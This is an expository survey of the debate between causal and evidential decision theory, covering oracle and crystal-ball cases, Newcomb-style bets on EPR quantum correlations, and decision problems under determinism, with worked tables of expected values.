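As you lean towards marking your own gift, you become more hopeful about the toy, but this improves both options by the same amount, so CDT always ranks them equally. If marking your own gift cost a penny and marking your sister's were free, CDT would recommend saving the penny, while EDT would recommend paying almost as much as the toy is worth to you to mark your own.

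CDT's verdict depends on what would have happened if you had chosen differently. Suppose you mark your own gift and find the toy. Gallow argues that if you had marked your sister's gift instead, she would have got a lump of coal with a sticker on it. He imagines a choice that earlier events did not influence and asks what else would have had to change, and Santa's packing would have stayed the same. One could object that your sister would have got the toy, because the oracle, who tells the truth, had already spoken. Gallow replies that this reasoning holds your whole causal past fixed, which isn't possible here because your choice helped to cause the oracle's announcement and so is itself part of that past.

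### Supposing the act before taking in the news

In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016), Hitchcock developed a rule for agents who meet time travellers or own crystal balls. He started from Meek and Glymour's idea that a choice is an intervention, free of earlier causes. Someone who follows CDT takes in all her evidence and then supposes that she performs an act, and Hitchcock's rule reverses the order.

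Gallow works out what this means for the sticker. Before the oracle speaks, there are four equally likely cases. The table shows their probabilities as you consider marking your own gift, in each of the two orders:

| Toy in | Sticker on | At the start | Suppose the act | Then take in the news | Take in the news | Then suppose the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your gift | Your gift | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
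| Your gift | Sister's gift | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sister's gift | Your gift | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Sister's gift | Sister's gift | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

When you suppose that you mark your own gift, you move the sticker to it and leave the toy where it was. The news rules out both cases in which the sticker is on the coal. If you suppose the act first and then take in the news, the only case left is one in which you have the toy, so marking your own gift has a value of 1. The same steps for your sister's gift leave only a case in which she has the toy, so marking hers has a value of 0. If you take in the news first, as CDT requires, you have an even chance of the toy whichever gift you mark.

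In the last column, half the probability goes to a case that the oracle has ruled out. That seems to count against CDT, but its defenders are asking what would happen if you did something you may not in fact do, and what the oracle told you might not be true in that situation.

The two orders give different answers only if the news is about something your choice can influence. In Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, the agent has no such news, so Hitchcock's rule agrees with CDT. Under his rule, a match can give you a reason to choose an option if you learned about it from the future, but not if it comes from a common cause.

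His rule looks most plausible in a case by Andy Egan, which Stern describes. You have a time machine and can visit the Library of Alexandria just before it burns down. You can either send a fleet of fire engines or go yourself and steal one book. Suppose the engines have a 90% chance of saving every book and otherwise save none, while you have a 90% chance of getting away with your one book. On these chances, sending the engines is much better. But you know from history that the library burned. If you suppose that you send the engines and then account for this history, the only remaining possibility is that they fail. If you suppose instead that you steal a book, the history doesn't change your chances. The rule therefore tells you to steal the book, as Egan thinks you should.

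### The broken door

Stern thinks this rule lets you use correlations that a causal decision theorist should ignore. He uses an example from Nevin Climenhaga. Tonight a burglar will roll a die to choose one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood, and will break down its door if the door is still standing. Your crystal ball shows that your door will be down tomorrow morning. Should you kick it down yourself, even though that would hurt your foot?

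Suppose that a burglary would cost you $10,000, that kicking down your door would hurt as much as losing $50, and that only you or the burglar could break the door. If you suppose that you kick it, the crystal ball gives you no evidence of a burglary, because your kick already explains the broken door. The risk of burglary stays at one in 1,000, and the value of kicking is −$60. If you suppose that you leave the door alone, only the burglar could have broken it, and the value is −$10,000. Under Hitchcock's rule, you should therefore kick down your own door, even though kicking it has no effect on the burglar's die.

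Stern agrees that the agent should treat her choice as an intervention, but he thinks she should treat the news as one too. While deliberating, she should reason as if something independent of both her and the burglar will break the door. The broken door is then no evidence of a burglary, and the risk of a burglary is one in 1,000 whether she kicks the door or not. Leaving the door alone is worth −$10, and kicking it is worth −$60.

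The same approach would make her indifferent about the sticker, as CDT is. If something unconnected with the gifts had made the oracle speak, her words would be no evidence about the toy, and each option would have a value of 0.5. In the table below, q is the probability of a burglary given everything the agent knows:

| Rule | Mark your gift | Mark sister's gift | Kick the door | Leave the door |
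|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 1 | 0 | −$60 | −$10,000 |
| Suppose the act, then take in the news | 1 | 0 | −$60 | −$10,000 |
| CDT | y | y | −$10,000q − $50 | −$10,000q |
| Treat both act and news as interventions | 0.5 | 0.5 | −$60 | −$10 |

The rules in the last two rows recommend the same choice but differ on how worried you should be. Seeing your broken door in a crystal ball is a good reason to expect a burglar, and the last rule gives it no weight. Stern accepts that the agent shouldn't actually believe the door will come down for unrelated reasons. He says only that she should set the other possibilities aside while she decides.

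That can lead to bad decisions. Suppose you can't kick down the door, but you can buy insurance for $100 that would cover the whole loss. Buying insurance has no effect on the door, so Stern's special treatment of the news doesn't apply, and you should expect a burglary and buy the insurance. Now suppose you can buy insurance, kick the door or do nothing. Because one of your options can now affect the door, you have to treat the news as an intervention. The risk of burglary falls to one in 1,000, so doing nothing has an expected loss of $10, which is better than paying $100. If you follow the rule, you give up the insurance because you gained the option of kicking the door, even though the rule also rejects that option. Price made a similar objection to Lewis by adding the option of declining to bet.

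Gallow objects with a different case, in which you can take either $1 or $100 and the oracle says you will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If you hold that fixed when you compare the options, they seem equally good, so taking the $1 is rationally permissible. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, replies that someone who is certain the news will come true because of her own choice isn't making a genuine choice, so the standards of rational choice don't apply to her and it doesn't matter what she does. This is hard to accept when she could simply take the $100.

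To explain why such choices aren't genuine, Stern proposes "chance indifference", the principle that a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance beforehand. In his 2026 summary, *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, he says the principle may fit the common-sense idea that nothing inclines you either way when a choice is really yours, but grants that it may be too strict. His example is a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Smoking makes low birth weight more likely, so the news raises the chance that she will smoke, and her options no longer have equal chances.

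However, the principle doesn't exclude the sticker case. In the table of four cases, your probability of marking your own gift is 1/2 both before and after you hear the news, even though the news links your choice to the toy. Chance indifference therefore gives you no reason to treat this news as an intervention, and if you don't, you get Hitchcock's values of 1 and 0 again.

### A friend who can see inside

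Gallow thinks that a causal decision theorist should be indifferent about the sticker because she is already indifferent in a case he calls "no difference", which involves an ordinary predictor. You may take the left box or the right box. Yesterday an accurate predictor put $100 in each box if he expected you to take the left one, and $10 in each if he expected you to take the right one. Under EDT, the left box is worth $100 and the right box $10. Under CDT, both are worth $100 × l + $10 × (1 − l), where l is your probability of taking the left box.

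Many people feel that they should take the left box. Gallow thinks they are confusing control over what to believe with control over the facts. Leaning towards the left box makes it reasonable for you to think that each box holds $100, but it doesn't put any money there. To dispel the illusion, he suggests imagining that a friend is choosing and that you can see into the boxes. Whatever you see, she will get the same amount from either one. If she follows EDT, she would pay up to $90 to take the left box, and you could see that she would gain nothing by paying.

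The test gives the same result for the sticker. Suppose your sister is choosing, and she would pay $90 to mark her own gift because the toy is worth $100 to her. You have looked inside both gifts and know that she will unwrap the same thing wherever the sticker goes. Gallow concludes that a causal decision theorist shouldn't care whether the illusion of control comes from a good prediction or from a glimpse of the future.

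A follower of EDT can agree with everything the friend says. If she could see inside the gifts herself, she wouldn't pay for the sticker either, because she would learn nothing new about the toy from its position. The friend is indifferent because she has information that the agent lacks, and people have to choose using the information they have. A doctor may be right to prescribe a mediocre but safe drug if she can't tell which of two others would cure the patient and which would kill him, even though someone who knew would never choose the safe one.

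But the doctor can't tell which drug the better-informed person would recommend, whereas with the sticker you know in advance that your friend would be indifferent whatever she saw. An evidential decision theorist has to reply that even knowing this doesn't settle what you should do if what the friend sees is correlated with your choice. Evidential decision theorists answer the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem the same way, so the friend test is unlikely to persuade anyone who rejected that argument.

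The friend is also in a stranger position than in Newcomb's problem. If she sees the toy in your sister's gift and fully trusts the oracle, she can work out that you will mark that gift, so she is comparing what you will do with something she is certain you won't do. If she told you what she had seen, you could put the sticker on the coal and prove the oracle wrong. Gallow can reply that we often think a friend is making a mistake even when we are sure they will make it. In "no difference", too, someone who trusts the predictor and sees $100 in each box knows that her friend will take the left one.

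### Who hears from the oracle

A better argument against EDT comes from comparing two groups of people. Imagine 100 people who always mark their own gift. Santa packs the gifts without regard to the sticker, so about 50 of them get the toy. The oracle can truthfully tell only those 50 that the gift with the sticker contains the toy. Everyone who hears this news and marks her own gift gets the toy, but she would have got it whichever gift she marked. Now imagine 100 people who always mark their sister's gift. About 50 of them also get the toy, but the oracle can give the news only to the other 50, who get coal.

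Neither group has more toys. People who mark their own gift seem to do better only if you count just those who heard the news, and that habit determined who could hear it. The same mistake made one-boxers look better off against the coin-tossing predictor.

If the predictor in "no difference" puts money in the boxes for 100 people who always take the left one and 100 who always take the right one, the first group get $100 each and the second group get $10 each. The choices and the payoffs have a common cause, because the predictor responds to whatever in people makes them choose left or right. Santa doesn't respond to anything like that, so the argument that one-boxers are rich, whatever its merit in Newcomb's problem, has no counterpart for people who mark their own gift.

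An evidential decision theorist may answer that you have already heard the oracle, so you should compare yourself only with others who have. Among them, everyone who marks her own gift gets the toy, and nobody who marks her sister's does. EDT does make this comparison, because it uses all the evidence you have. But someone who knows she follows EDT can already be sure that she will mark her own gift. She can therefore conclude that the toy is hers as soon as she hears the oracle, before she touches the sticker, so she has no reason to pay $90 for that news.

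### Can the sticker affect what Santa did?

According to Gallow, Roberts thinks you can rationally mark your own gift in order to get the toy. Roberts infers that your choice of gift has an effect on the past, because it causes Santa to have packed the toy for you. Price's account of causation, which defines causes by their use in deciding, leads to the same conclusion.

Gallow argues in the opposite direction. He assumes that the sticker has no effect on Santa and concludes that it is no use for getting the toy. Both philosophers assume that an act is a means to an outcome only if it helps cause that outcome. A follower of EDT can reject that assumption and recommend the sticker without claiming that the sticker changes the past.

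A well-known objection to backward causation is the bilking argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* traces to a 1956 paper by Max Black. If a later act supposedly causes an earlier event, you could wait to see whether the event has happened and then do the opposite of what the theory predicts. Here you could tear a corner of the wrapping, see that your gift contains coal, and put the sticker on it. If you succeed, the oracle was wrong. Someone who sides with Roberts can answer that the sticker affects the past only if you can't find out beforehand what is in the gifts. That would protect the view from the experiment, but then tearing the paper slightly could take away your influence over Santa.

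The sticker would give you real control if something forced the match to occur. *A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024) calls this a constrained collider and illustrates it with Death in Damascus. Suppose Fate requires you and Death to meet. Whether you ride to Aleppo or stay in Damascus, Death has to be there, so in effect you control where he goes. Learning that a meeting happened doesn't show that anyone had such control. Someone who reads in a chronicle that a traveller met Death can work out where Death was from where the traveller went, but it doesn't follow that Death would have been in the other city if the traveller had gone there. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) makes the general point that you can't normally infer what would have happened otherwise from correlations that come from learning of a joint effect.

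Gallow's oracle only sees what happens and reports it, so about 50 of the 100 people who put the sticker on their own gifts will get coal. If Fate instead guaranteed that the gift with the sticker contained the toy, all 100 would get a toy, and Roberts would be right to call the sticker a means of getting it.

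## Do quantum experiments link bets and outcomes without a common cause?

When physicists in the laboratory measure pairs of particles that have flown far apart, the results are correlated in a way that no ordinary common cause, such as properties the particles carried with them, can explain. Some philosophers have designed bets on these results and argued that CDT recommends the losing side.

### Two receivers with three settings

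The physicist David Mermin described a simple version of the experiment in 1981. A source sends one particle to receiver A and another to receiver B, which may be miles away. Each receiver has a switch with three settings, 1, 2 and 3, and shows "yes" or "no" when its particle arrives.

The two readings always agree when both switches are on the same setting, but agree in only 25% of runs when the settings differ. Each receiver on its own displays "yes" half the time, whatever the setting of either switch, so the pattern appears only when someone compares the two records. Someone at A therefore can't tell from the readings there which setting B is on, and nobody can use the apparatus to send a message.

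The particles are entangled, meaning quantum theory gives a complete description of the pair but not of either particle alone. Each receiver contains a magnet that measures its particle's spin along one of three directions, 120 degrees apart. *Quantum phenomena may have macroscopic counterparts* explains that when the two settings differ, the theory gives a probability of 1/8 that both readings are "yes" and 1/8 that both are "no", so the readings match with probability 1/4. Philosophers often call these the EPR correlations, after Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, who published a related thought experiment in 1935.

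### Why shared instructions fail

The perfect agreement at matching settings looks like the work of a common cause. Perhaps both particles leave the source with the same instructions. These would have to cover all three settings, because, as *Quantum entanglement, fair sampling, and reality* (2007) points out, the experimenters needn't choose a setting until the particles have separated. Let YYN mean "yes" at settings 1 and 2 and "no" at setting 3. There are eight possible sets of instructions:

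| Instructions | Different settings at which the readings agree | Share of the three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| YYY or NNN | 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3 | 1 |
| YYN or NNY | 1 and 2 | 1/3 |
| YNY or NYN | 1 and 3 | 1/3 |
| NYY or YNN | 2 and 3 | 1/3 |

With three settings and only two possible readings, the instructions must give at least two settings the same reading. So if the experimenters use each pair of different settings equally often, the readings should agree in at least a third of those runs, however common each set of instructions is. In 600 runs, the instructions would produce at least about 200 agreements. Quantum theory predicts about 150, and experiments have repeatedly confirmed predictions of this kind. In 2015, several teams confirmed them in tests that closed the main loopholes in earlier experiments.

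Letting the common cause leave something to chance doesn't help. Suppose that, given the common cause, receiver A displays "yes" at setting 1 with probability p and receiver B does so with probability q. If the common cause screens off the two readings from each other, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which equals 1 only when p and q are both 1 or both 0. A common cause that screens off the readings and explains their perfect agreement must therefore fix the reading for every setting, which gives the same eight sets of instructions as before.

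John Bell proved the first result of this kind in 1964. His proof assumes outcome independence, which means that one reading tells you nothing more about the other once you know the particles' shared past and both settings. It also assumes parameter independence, which means that the reading at one receiver doesn't depend on the setting of the other. Each measurement must have a single result, and the settings must be independent of whatever the particles carry. *Review of "Just Plain Wrong"* (2025) notes that this last assumption requires only that each set of instructions meets the different pairs of settings equally often, however common or rare that set is.

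Without that last assumption, instructions could produce the observed figures. When the switches were going to be on 1 and 2, the source could send YYY in a quarter of the runs and YNN in the rest, swapping "yes" and "no" half the time. It could do something similar for the other pairs. But the experimenters can choose their settings by rolling dice or measuring radiation from the early universe, so the instructions would also have to match the dice rolls or the radiation measurements. Most physicists find this hard to believe, and many call it a conspiracy. Reichenbach's principle therefore survives only if some other assumption fails or if the common cause also affects the experimenters' choices.

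### The marble game

The physicist Eric Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, turned a similar experiment into an analogue of Newcomb's problem. Alice is in Amsterdam with a long row of boxes, and Charlie is in Brisbane with a matching row. Each box has a red button and a green one. Pressing a button releases a marble marked +1 or −1, and each box releases only one marble. For every pair of boxes, the game-show host multiplies the two numbers. He then averages the products separately for each combination of buttons, with Alice's button first, and works out a score:

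F = average(red, red) + average(red, green) + average(green, red) − average(green, green)

Alice wins $1,000,000 if F is greater than 2.8 and nothing if it isn't. She may also decline to play and take $1,000.

Suppose each box already contains a red marble and a green one. Call the numbers on Alice's marbles a and a′ and those on Charlie's b and b′, with the red marble first. A single pair of boxes would then contribute:

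ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′)

One of the brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2. If the buttons are independent of the marbles, F can't be greater than 2 except by luck. With entangled particles instead of marbles, F can reach 2√2, or about 2.83.

The host says that the marbles match the buttons players will press, and Alice has seen almost every player win. EDT therefore recommends playing, which is worth nearly $1,000,000. Cavalcanti argues that a follower of CDT would decline and take the $1,000. Because her buttons don't influence the numbers, she must calculate as if buttons and numbers were uncorrelated, and so she expects a score of no more than 2.

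If Alice could look inside a box, she could find out which button it was prepared for and press the other one, but the host says that opening a box destroys the marbles. Cavalcanti argues that in the quantum version an agent can't know the hidden values even in principle, because if she did, she could use them to send signals faster than light where the score exceeds 2. This gives the game an advantage over the usual Newcomb story, since a well-informed friend can't look inside for her and a craving or tickle can't reveal the values in advance.

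But the calculation treats Charlie's choices as if they were Alice's. Ahmed and Caulton (2014) object, in a note to *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, that Charlie's buttons are part of the world as Alice finds it, so CDT lets her take account of any correlation between them and the marbles. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the marbles depend only on Charlie's buttons. In boxes where he is going to press red, every marble is +1. In boxes where he is going to press green, Alice's green marble is −1 and the rest are +1. F is then 4 as long as Alice uses both of her buttons in both groups of boxes, and CDT would recommend playing. The limit of 2 applies to her calculation only if the marbles are also independent of what Charlie does.

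### One person sets both switches

Ahmed and Caulton avoid this problem by using Mermin's apparatus and letting one person choose both settings. Ahmed also used the argument in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The philosopher Schwarz, in *Betting on collapse*, describes the book's version. You choose two different settings, one for each receiver, and bet on whether the readings will be the same or different. A winning bet on "same" pays $2 and a winning bet on "different" pays $1. The evidential values are:

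V(bet on same) = $2 × 0.25 = $0.50

V(bet on different) = $1 × 0.75 = $0.75

EDT recommends betting on "different" whichever pair of settings you choose. The argument that CDT disagrees begins with a simpler bet. Suppose both switches are on setting 1, and you can pay z for a bet that returns $1 if the readings agree. They always do, so the bet is worth 1 − z under EDT. For a causal decision theorist who gives agreement a probability of x, it is worth x − z. If x is less than 1, they will turn down a certain profit at any price between x and 1. To avoid this, they must be certain that the readings would agree.

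Suppose she also thinks that the two readings are causally independent, and that their chances must therefore be independent too. By the same equation as before, agreement is certain only if the reading for each setting is fixed, so she must reason as if there were instructions. Her probabilities of agreement for the three pairs of different settings must then add up to at least 1. If they are equal, each is at least 1/3, and if each is exactly 1/3, both bets are worth $0.67 to her.

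If the probabilities are unequal, some bet on "same" is still at least as good as any bet on "different". The best bet on "different" uses the pair least likely to agree, and is worth 1 minus that pair's probability of agreeing. This is at most the sum of the other two probabilities, which is at most twice the larger of them. A $2 bet on "same" at the pair with that larger probability is worth twice that probability.

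A causal decision theorist who is indifferent could still choose the better bet by luck. Raising the prize for "same" to $2.10 prevents this:

| | Bet on same | Bet on different |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, prize of $2 for same | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| CDT, prize of $2 for same | $0.67 | $0.67 |
| EDT, prize of $2.10 for same | $0.53 | $0.75 |
| CDT, prize of $2.10 for same | $0.70 | $0.67 |

Over 100 rounds with the higher prize, betting on "same" would win about $52.50, and betting on "different" would win about $75. Ahmed and Caulton think one-boxing is better than two-boxing for essentially the same statistical reason.

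### Which explanations cause the conflict

Ahmed and Caulton consider eight hypotheses about what explains the correlations, and find that the theories conflict under three of them. Under one of these three, the particles carry instructions that are correlated with your settings, although your choice doesn't influence them. The source of the particles then resembles Newcomb's predictor. Ahmed and Caulton allow that the instructions might influence your choice, share a common cause with it, or be correlated with it without any causal connection. Your choice and the outcome lack a common cause only in the last case.

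On the second hypothesis, there are no instructions, and the two readings are correlated with each other without any cause. On the third, the reading at one receiver is correlated with the setting of the other, again without any cause.

If the choice of setting has an influence that explains the correlation, CDT takes that influence into account and recommends the same bet as EDT. The choice might affect the particles' past, or it might affect the distant receiver faster than light, as in the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation of quantum mechanics.

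Ahmed and Caulton also concede that no version of the many-worlds interpretation produces the conflict. On that interpretation, both "yes" and "no" occur at each receiver, in different branches of the world. The argument about fixed readings depends on each receiver displaying just one of them, so it doesn't apply. But Ahmed and Caulton argue that any non-zero credence in one of the three troublesome hypotheses is enough to create the conflict, so a causal decision theorist can't avoid it merely by thinking that many worlds is probably right.

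### How much a small doubt costs

Their extension works by adjusting the prizes. Suppose you are 99% sure that CDT can use the quantum probabilities, but give 1% to a hypothesis on which it must use 1/3 for each pair of settings. Your causal probability of agreement is then 0.99 × 1/4 + 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.2508. If "same" pays $2.99 and "different" still pays $1, the values are:

| | Bet on same | Bet on different |
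|---|---|---|
| EDT | $0.7475 | $0.7500 |
| CDT | $0.7500 | $0.7492 |

If your doubt is smaller, the prize must be closer to $3, but some prize below $3 will always separate the theories. This loss is odd because you know that the readings will agree a quarter of the time, as all the hypotheses imply. You lose money only because you are unsure what explains the results. But the loss is just a quarter of a cent per round, so it is a weaker practical objection to CDT than the loss to someone who fully accepts one of the three hypotheses.

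Cavalcanti makes a similar claim about the marble game. If Alice assigns 1% probability to a hypothesis that limits F to 2, her expected score is at most 2.82, and he suggests that the host can exploit this by raising the target above her expected score. Raising the target isn't enough when the prize is all-or-nothing, because even with a target of 2.825, Alice would be 99% sure of winning. Playing would be worth $990,000 to her under CDT, far more than the $1,000 for declining. The host has to raise the sure payment instead. If he offers her $995,000 not to play, under CDT she should accept, although she knows that players almost always win the million.

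According to Cavalcanti, causal decision theorists could also accept the result and say, as Lewis did of Newcomb's problem, that the riches are reserved for the irrational. People's bets would then reveal which explanation of quantum mechanics they believed, even though no measurement could tell the explanations apart.

### The reply from causal decision theorists

Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017) argue in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?* that the bets are not Newcomb problems. Harper and Gibbard put forward one of the first versions of CDT.

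In Newcomb's problem, your choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box. But once the switches are set, betting on "same" instead of "different" neither gives evidence about the readings nor influences them, so both theories should use the same probabilities.

Those probabilities should come from quantum theory, or just from the record of past experiments. Koberinski and colleagues hold that CDT doesn't determine the chances in the world. Under CDT, an agent should consider how likely each outcome would be if she acted in a certain way, and there is overwhelming evidence that two different settings would produce agreement a quarter of the time.

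They also find a contradiction in the argument against CDT. On the second hypothesis, the readings are correlated even given the settings and the particles' past, but Ahmed and Caulton require a causal decision theorist who accepts it to treat the readings as independent. On the third hypothesis, a reading depends on the distant setting, and Ahmed and Caulton require her to deny that too. Anyone who accepted these requirements, including a follower of EDT, would bet against the evidence.

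Ahmed and Caulton had tried to block this objection by saying that the relevant chances are those of a single run, which may differ from long-run frequencies. But if the chances of agreement for the three pairs add up to at least 1 on every run, so must their averages over many runs. The observed frequencies add up to only 3/4. Varying chances could explain this gap only if they were correlated with the settings people choose, which is the conspiracy that the second and third hypotheses were meant to avoid.

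Schwarz independently makes the same objection, and uses an example to question whether chances could measure causal influence in the way the argument requires. Suppose both switches were on setting 3 and the run is already over, but you haven't seen the readings. Someone offers you a bet that the readings agree. Buying the bet doesn't influence the readings, but that is no reason to put the chance of agreement at 1/2 when the receivers already show the same reading.

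The reply is less convincing for the first hypothesis, that the particles carry instructions that fit your choice of settings. Koberinski and colleagues answer that a theorem due to Bell, Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker rules out such instructions. But the example of the obliging source showed that instructions that vary with the settings can reproduce all the results of Mermin's apparatus, so the theorem doesn't remove the problem here.

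It helps to set the switches before you bet, because your settings are then already evidence about the instructions. You should put the probability of agreement at 1/4, so CDT recommends betting on "different". The conflict remains if you have to choose the settings and the bet together. Suppose you expect to use settings 1 and 2, and so give agreement there a probability of 1/4. The probabilities of agreement for the other two pairs must then add up to at least 3/4, so one of them must be at least 3/8. A $2.10 bet on "same" at that pair seems to be worth at least $0.79, which is more than the $0.75 you expect from betting on "different" at settings 1 and 2. But once you expect to use the new pair, its probability of agreement falls to 1/4, and another pair looks better. The traveller in Death in Damascus faces the same problem, so a causal decision theorist who can solve that case may be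 able to solve this one.

### Is it still a causal theory?

Koberinski and colleagues say that talk of causes in CDT was always a stand-in for talk of dependencies in nature. Quantum mechanics has shown that some lawlike dependencies may not be causal, and they think a causal decision theorist should count those too. This seems like a large concession, since they are defending CDT.

Stating causal decision theory (CDT) in terms of what would happen if the agent acted has some historical support. Gallow notes that the earliest versions of CDT did this and hardly mentioned causation. Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that a theory stated this way differs from CDT and improves on it. Gallow replies that such a theory is the most popular version of CDT.

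On the second hypothesis, the concession may be unnecessary. Ahmed and Caulton accept that each switch influences the reading on its own receiver. Someone who moves one switch from setting 1 to setting 2 while the other stays on 1 lowers the probability of agreement from 1 to 1/4. She can do that by influencing only the nearby reading. Her influence on whether the readings agree is therefore causal, even if the link between the readings has no cause.

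The third hypothesis is harder because, if a distant reading depends on your setting and you don't influence it, taking that dependence into account means choosing an act partly for something it doesn't cause. One could insist that any correlation predicted by a law of nature is causal. The philosopher Tim Maudlin wrote in a similar spirit that such a correlation indicates a causal connection. Ahmed and Caulton answer that if "causal" means only "connected by a law", the word is a label that explains nothing.

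Later work hasn't settled which explanation is right. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) keeps CDT's concern with what would happen if you chose differently, but drops the assumption that a different choice would leave the past and distant events unchanged. On such a view, CDT could recommend the winning bets even if the particles carried instructions. In a March talk, Hubert (2026) was still asking what causal story explains the correlations.

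People can use these correlations without knowing whether they have a common cause. *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents, such as AI programs, that must act on separate observations and can't communicate. Sharing entangled particles allows them more patterns of joint behaviour than a shared history does. In the marble game, suppose the two players try to get a product of −1 when both buttons are green and +1 otherwise, and all four combinations of buttons are equally common. A score of 2 means that they succeed 75% of the time, and a score of 2√2 means about 85%. Both EDT and CDT can recommend using the particles.

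If CDT is to count lawlike correlations that aren't causal, it needs a reason to exclude the one between choice and prediction in Newcomb's problem. Koberinski and colleagues suggest a reason when they say that no plausible causal mechanism would make the quantum correlations spurious. In the usual Newcomb story, the agent's character makes the correlation spurious because it screens off her choice from the prediction. But suppose a law of nature linked choices to predictions and nothing earlier screened them off. By the same standard, the agent should then count the link and take one box, and Ada should give up smoking if a law linked it to cancer without a lesion. The standard would exclude the correlation in Boxy Chewcomb, where the coin matches the choice only by accident. This version of CDT would still recommend taking both boxes when there is a common cause, but would agree with EDT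 when a law links choice and prediction without one.

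## Can a choice be evidence about the laws of nature?

Determinism is the view that the laws of nature, together with the complete state of the world at one time, fix everything that happens at all other times. If it is true, the laws link every choice to the distant past. If you know the laws and you raise your hand, you can infer that the world in 1900 was in one of the states that lead, under those laws, to your raising it. Raising your hand didn't affect the world in 1900. The link also doesn't depend on a third factor that caused both, because the state of the world in 1900 was itself an early cause of what you did.

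### A bet on yesterday

The philosopher Arif Ahmed built a decision problem on this link. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must choose between two bets on the same proposition P, which is that the state of the world yesterday was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 today. She would gain or lose these amounts:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

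Suzie believes that she is free to take either bet and that the past has already determined which one she will take. Let p be her probability for P. She can't influence yesterday, so CDT uses the same p for both options:

U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1's expected payoff is $9 higher than Bet 2's at every value of p. But Suzie knows that if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1, so EDT recommends Bet 2. If she faced the choice 100 times, she would lose $100 by following CDT and win $100 by following EDT.

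A causal decision theorist can answer, as two-boxers do, that Suzie would have done even worse with the other bet. This answer is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, where a 99% accurate predictor sometimes makes mistakes, so some players end up in each of the four cells of the table. If determinism is true, nobody ever wins $10 on Bet 1 or loses $10 on Bet 2, because that would require doing something that the past and the laws had ruled out. Each column of Suzie's table therefore compares a result that could happen with one that couldn't, and Bet 1's advantage depends on those comparisons.

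### Changing the past or breaking a law

Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, explains why determinism makes it hard to suppose that you act differently. You can't control the past or the laws of nature, so you should hold both fixed when you compare your options. But the past and the laws together allow only one of those options.

Lewis's solution was that if you had acted differently, the past would have been the same until just before your choice, when a small "miracle", an event that violates the actual laws, would have let you do so. Others, including Cian Dorr, hold the laws fixed. On their view, if you had acted differently, the world would always have been slightly different, perhaps only in the arrangement of some atoms.

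Lewis's solution causes trouble in a second case of Ahmed's, which Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, set out in detail. You are finishing a scientific paper on whether a certain system of deterministic laws, L, is true. You can endorse L or deny it, and you care only about being right. Suppose you are 99% sure of L, and let e be your probability that you will endorse it, whether or not it is true. Suppose also that if L is false, it would be false whatever you wrote. On Lewis's account, the possibilities are:

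| What is the case | Probability | If you endorsed L | If you denied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and you will endorse it | 0.99e | Right | Right, because L would be false |
| L is true and you will deny it | 0.99(1 − e) | Wrong, because L would be false | Wrong |
| L is false | 0.01 | Wrong | Right |

If being right is worth 1 and being wrong 0, endorsing L has a causal value of 0.99e and denying it has one of 0.99e + 0.01. Denying L is always slightly better, even if you have excellent evidence for L and are certain that you will endorse it. This absurd recommendation arises because you get credit for a law that would have failed only if you had denied it.

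Letting the past vary gives the right answer here, and in Suzie's case too. But Williamson and Sandgren reply with a bet on history. You are certain of determinism and almost certain of H, a complete description of the universe at some past moment, and you must endorse or deny H. If the past would have been different had you acted differently, the earlier argument works with H in place of L, and CDT allows you to deny something you are almost sure of. It is hard to imagine having strong evidence for H, but philosophers who take Newcomb's problem seriously can't easily dismiss a case for being far-fetched.

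### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no way of supposing an act can give causal decision theorists everything they want. He considers two problems in which you may raise your hand or keep it down. Let D be the proposition that a particular deterministic system of laws is true, and suppose you think D is more likely than not. In the first problem, raising your hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. You care only about being right, so you should obviously raise it.

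In the second problem, you care about something else. H now says that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that you raise your hand. You would greatly like H to be true, which is worth M to you, and you would slightly prefer to keep your hand down, which is worth T:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | M | 0 |
| Keep it down | M + T | T |

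This is the Newcomb table with a fact about 1900 in place of the million dollars, so anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should also keep their hand down.

To see the conflict, suppose you are 90% sure of D and hold that figure fixed. D and a raised hand entail H, so if you suppose you raise your hand, H must be at least 90% likely. D and a lowered hand rule out H, so if you suppose you keep it down, H can be at most 10% likely. The probability of H therefore changes with your choice. If you hold the probability of H fixed instead, the probability of D has to change.

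Elga's proof covers every theory that values an option by its expected value on the supposition that you choose it, including EDT and the usual versions of CDT. Any such theory gives some probability to each combination of H and D:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros mark combinations that are impossible given the act. The theory recommends endorsing D in the first problem only if a is greater than d + f. For it to recommend keeping your hand down in the second problem however small T is, a + b can't be greater than d. Together these conditions imply that b + f is less than zero, which is impossible because probabilities can't be negative.

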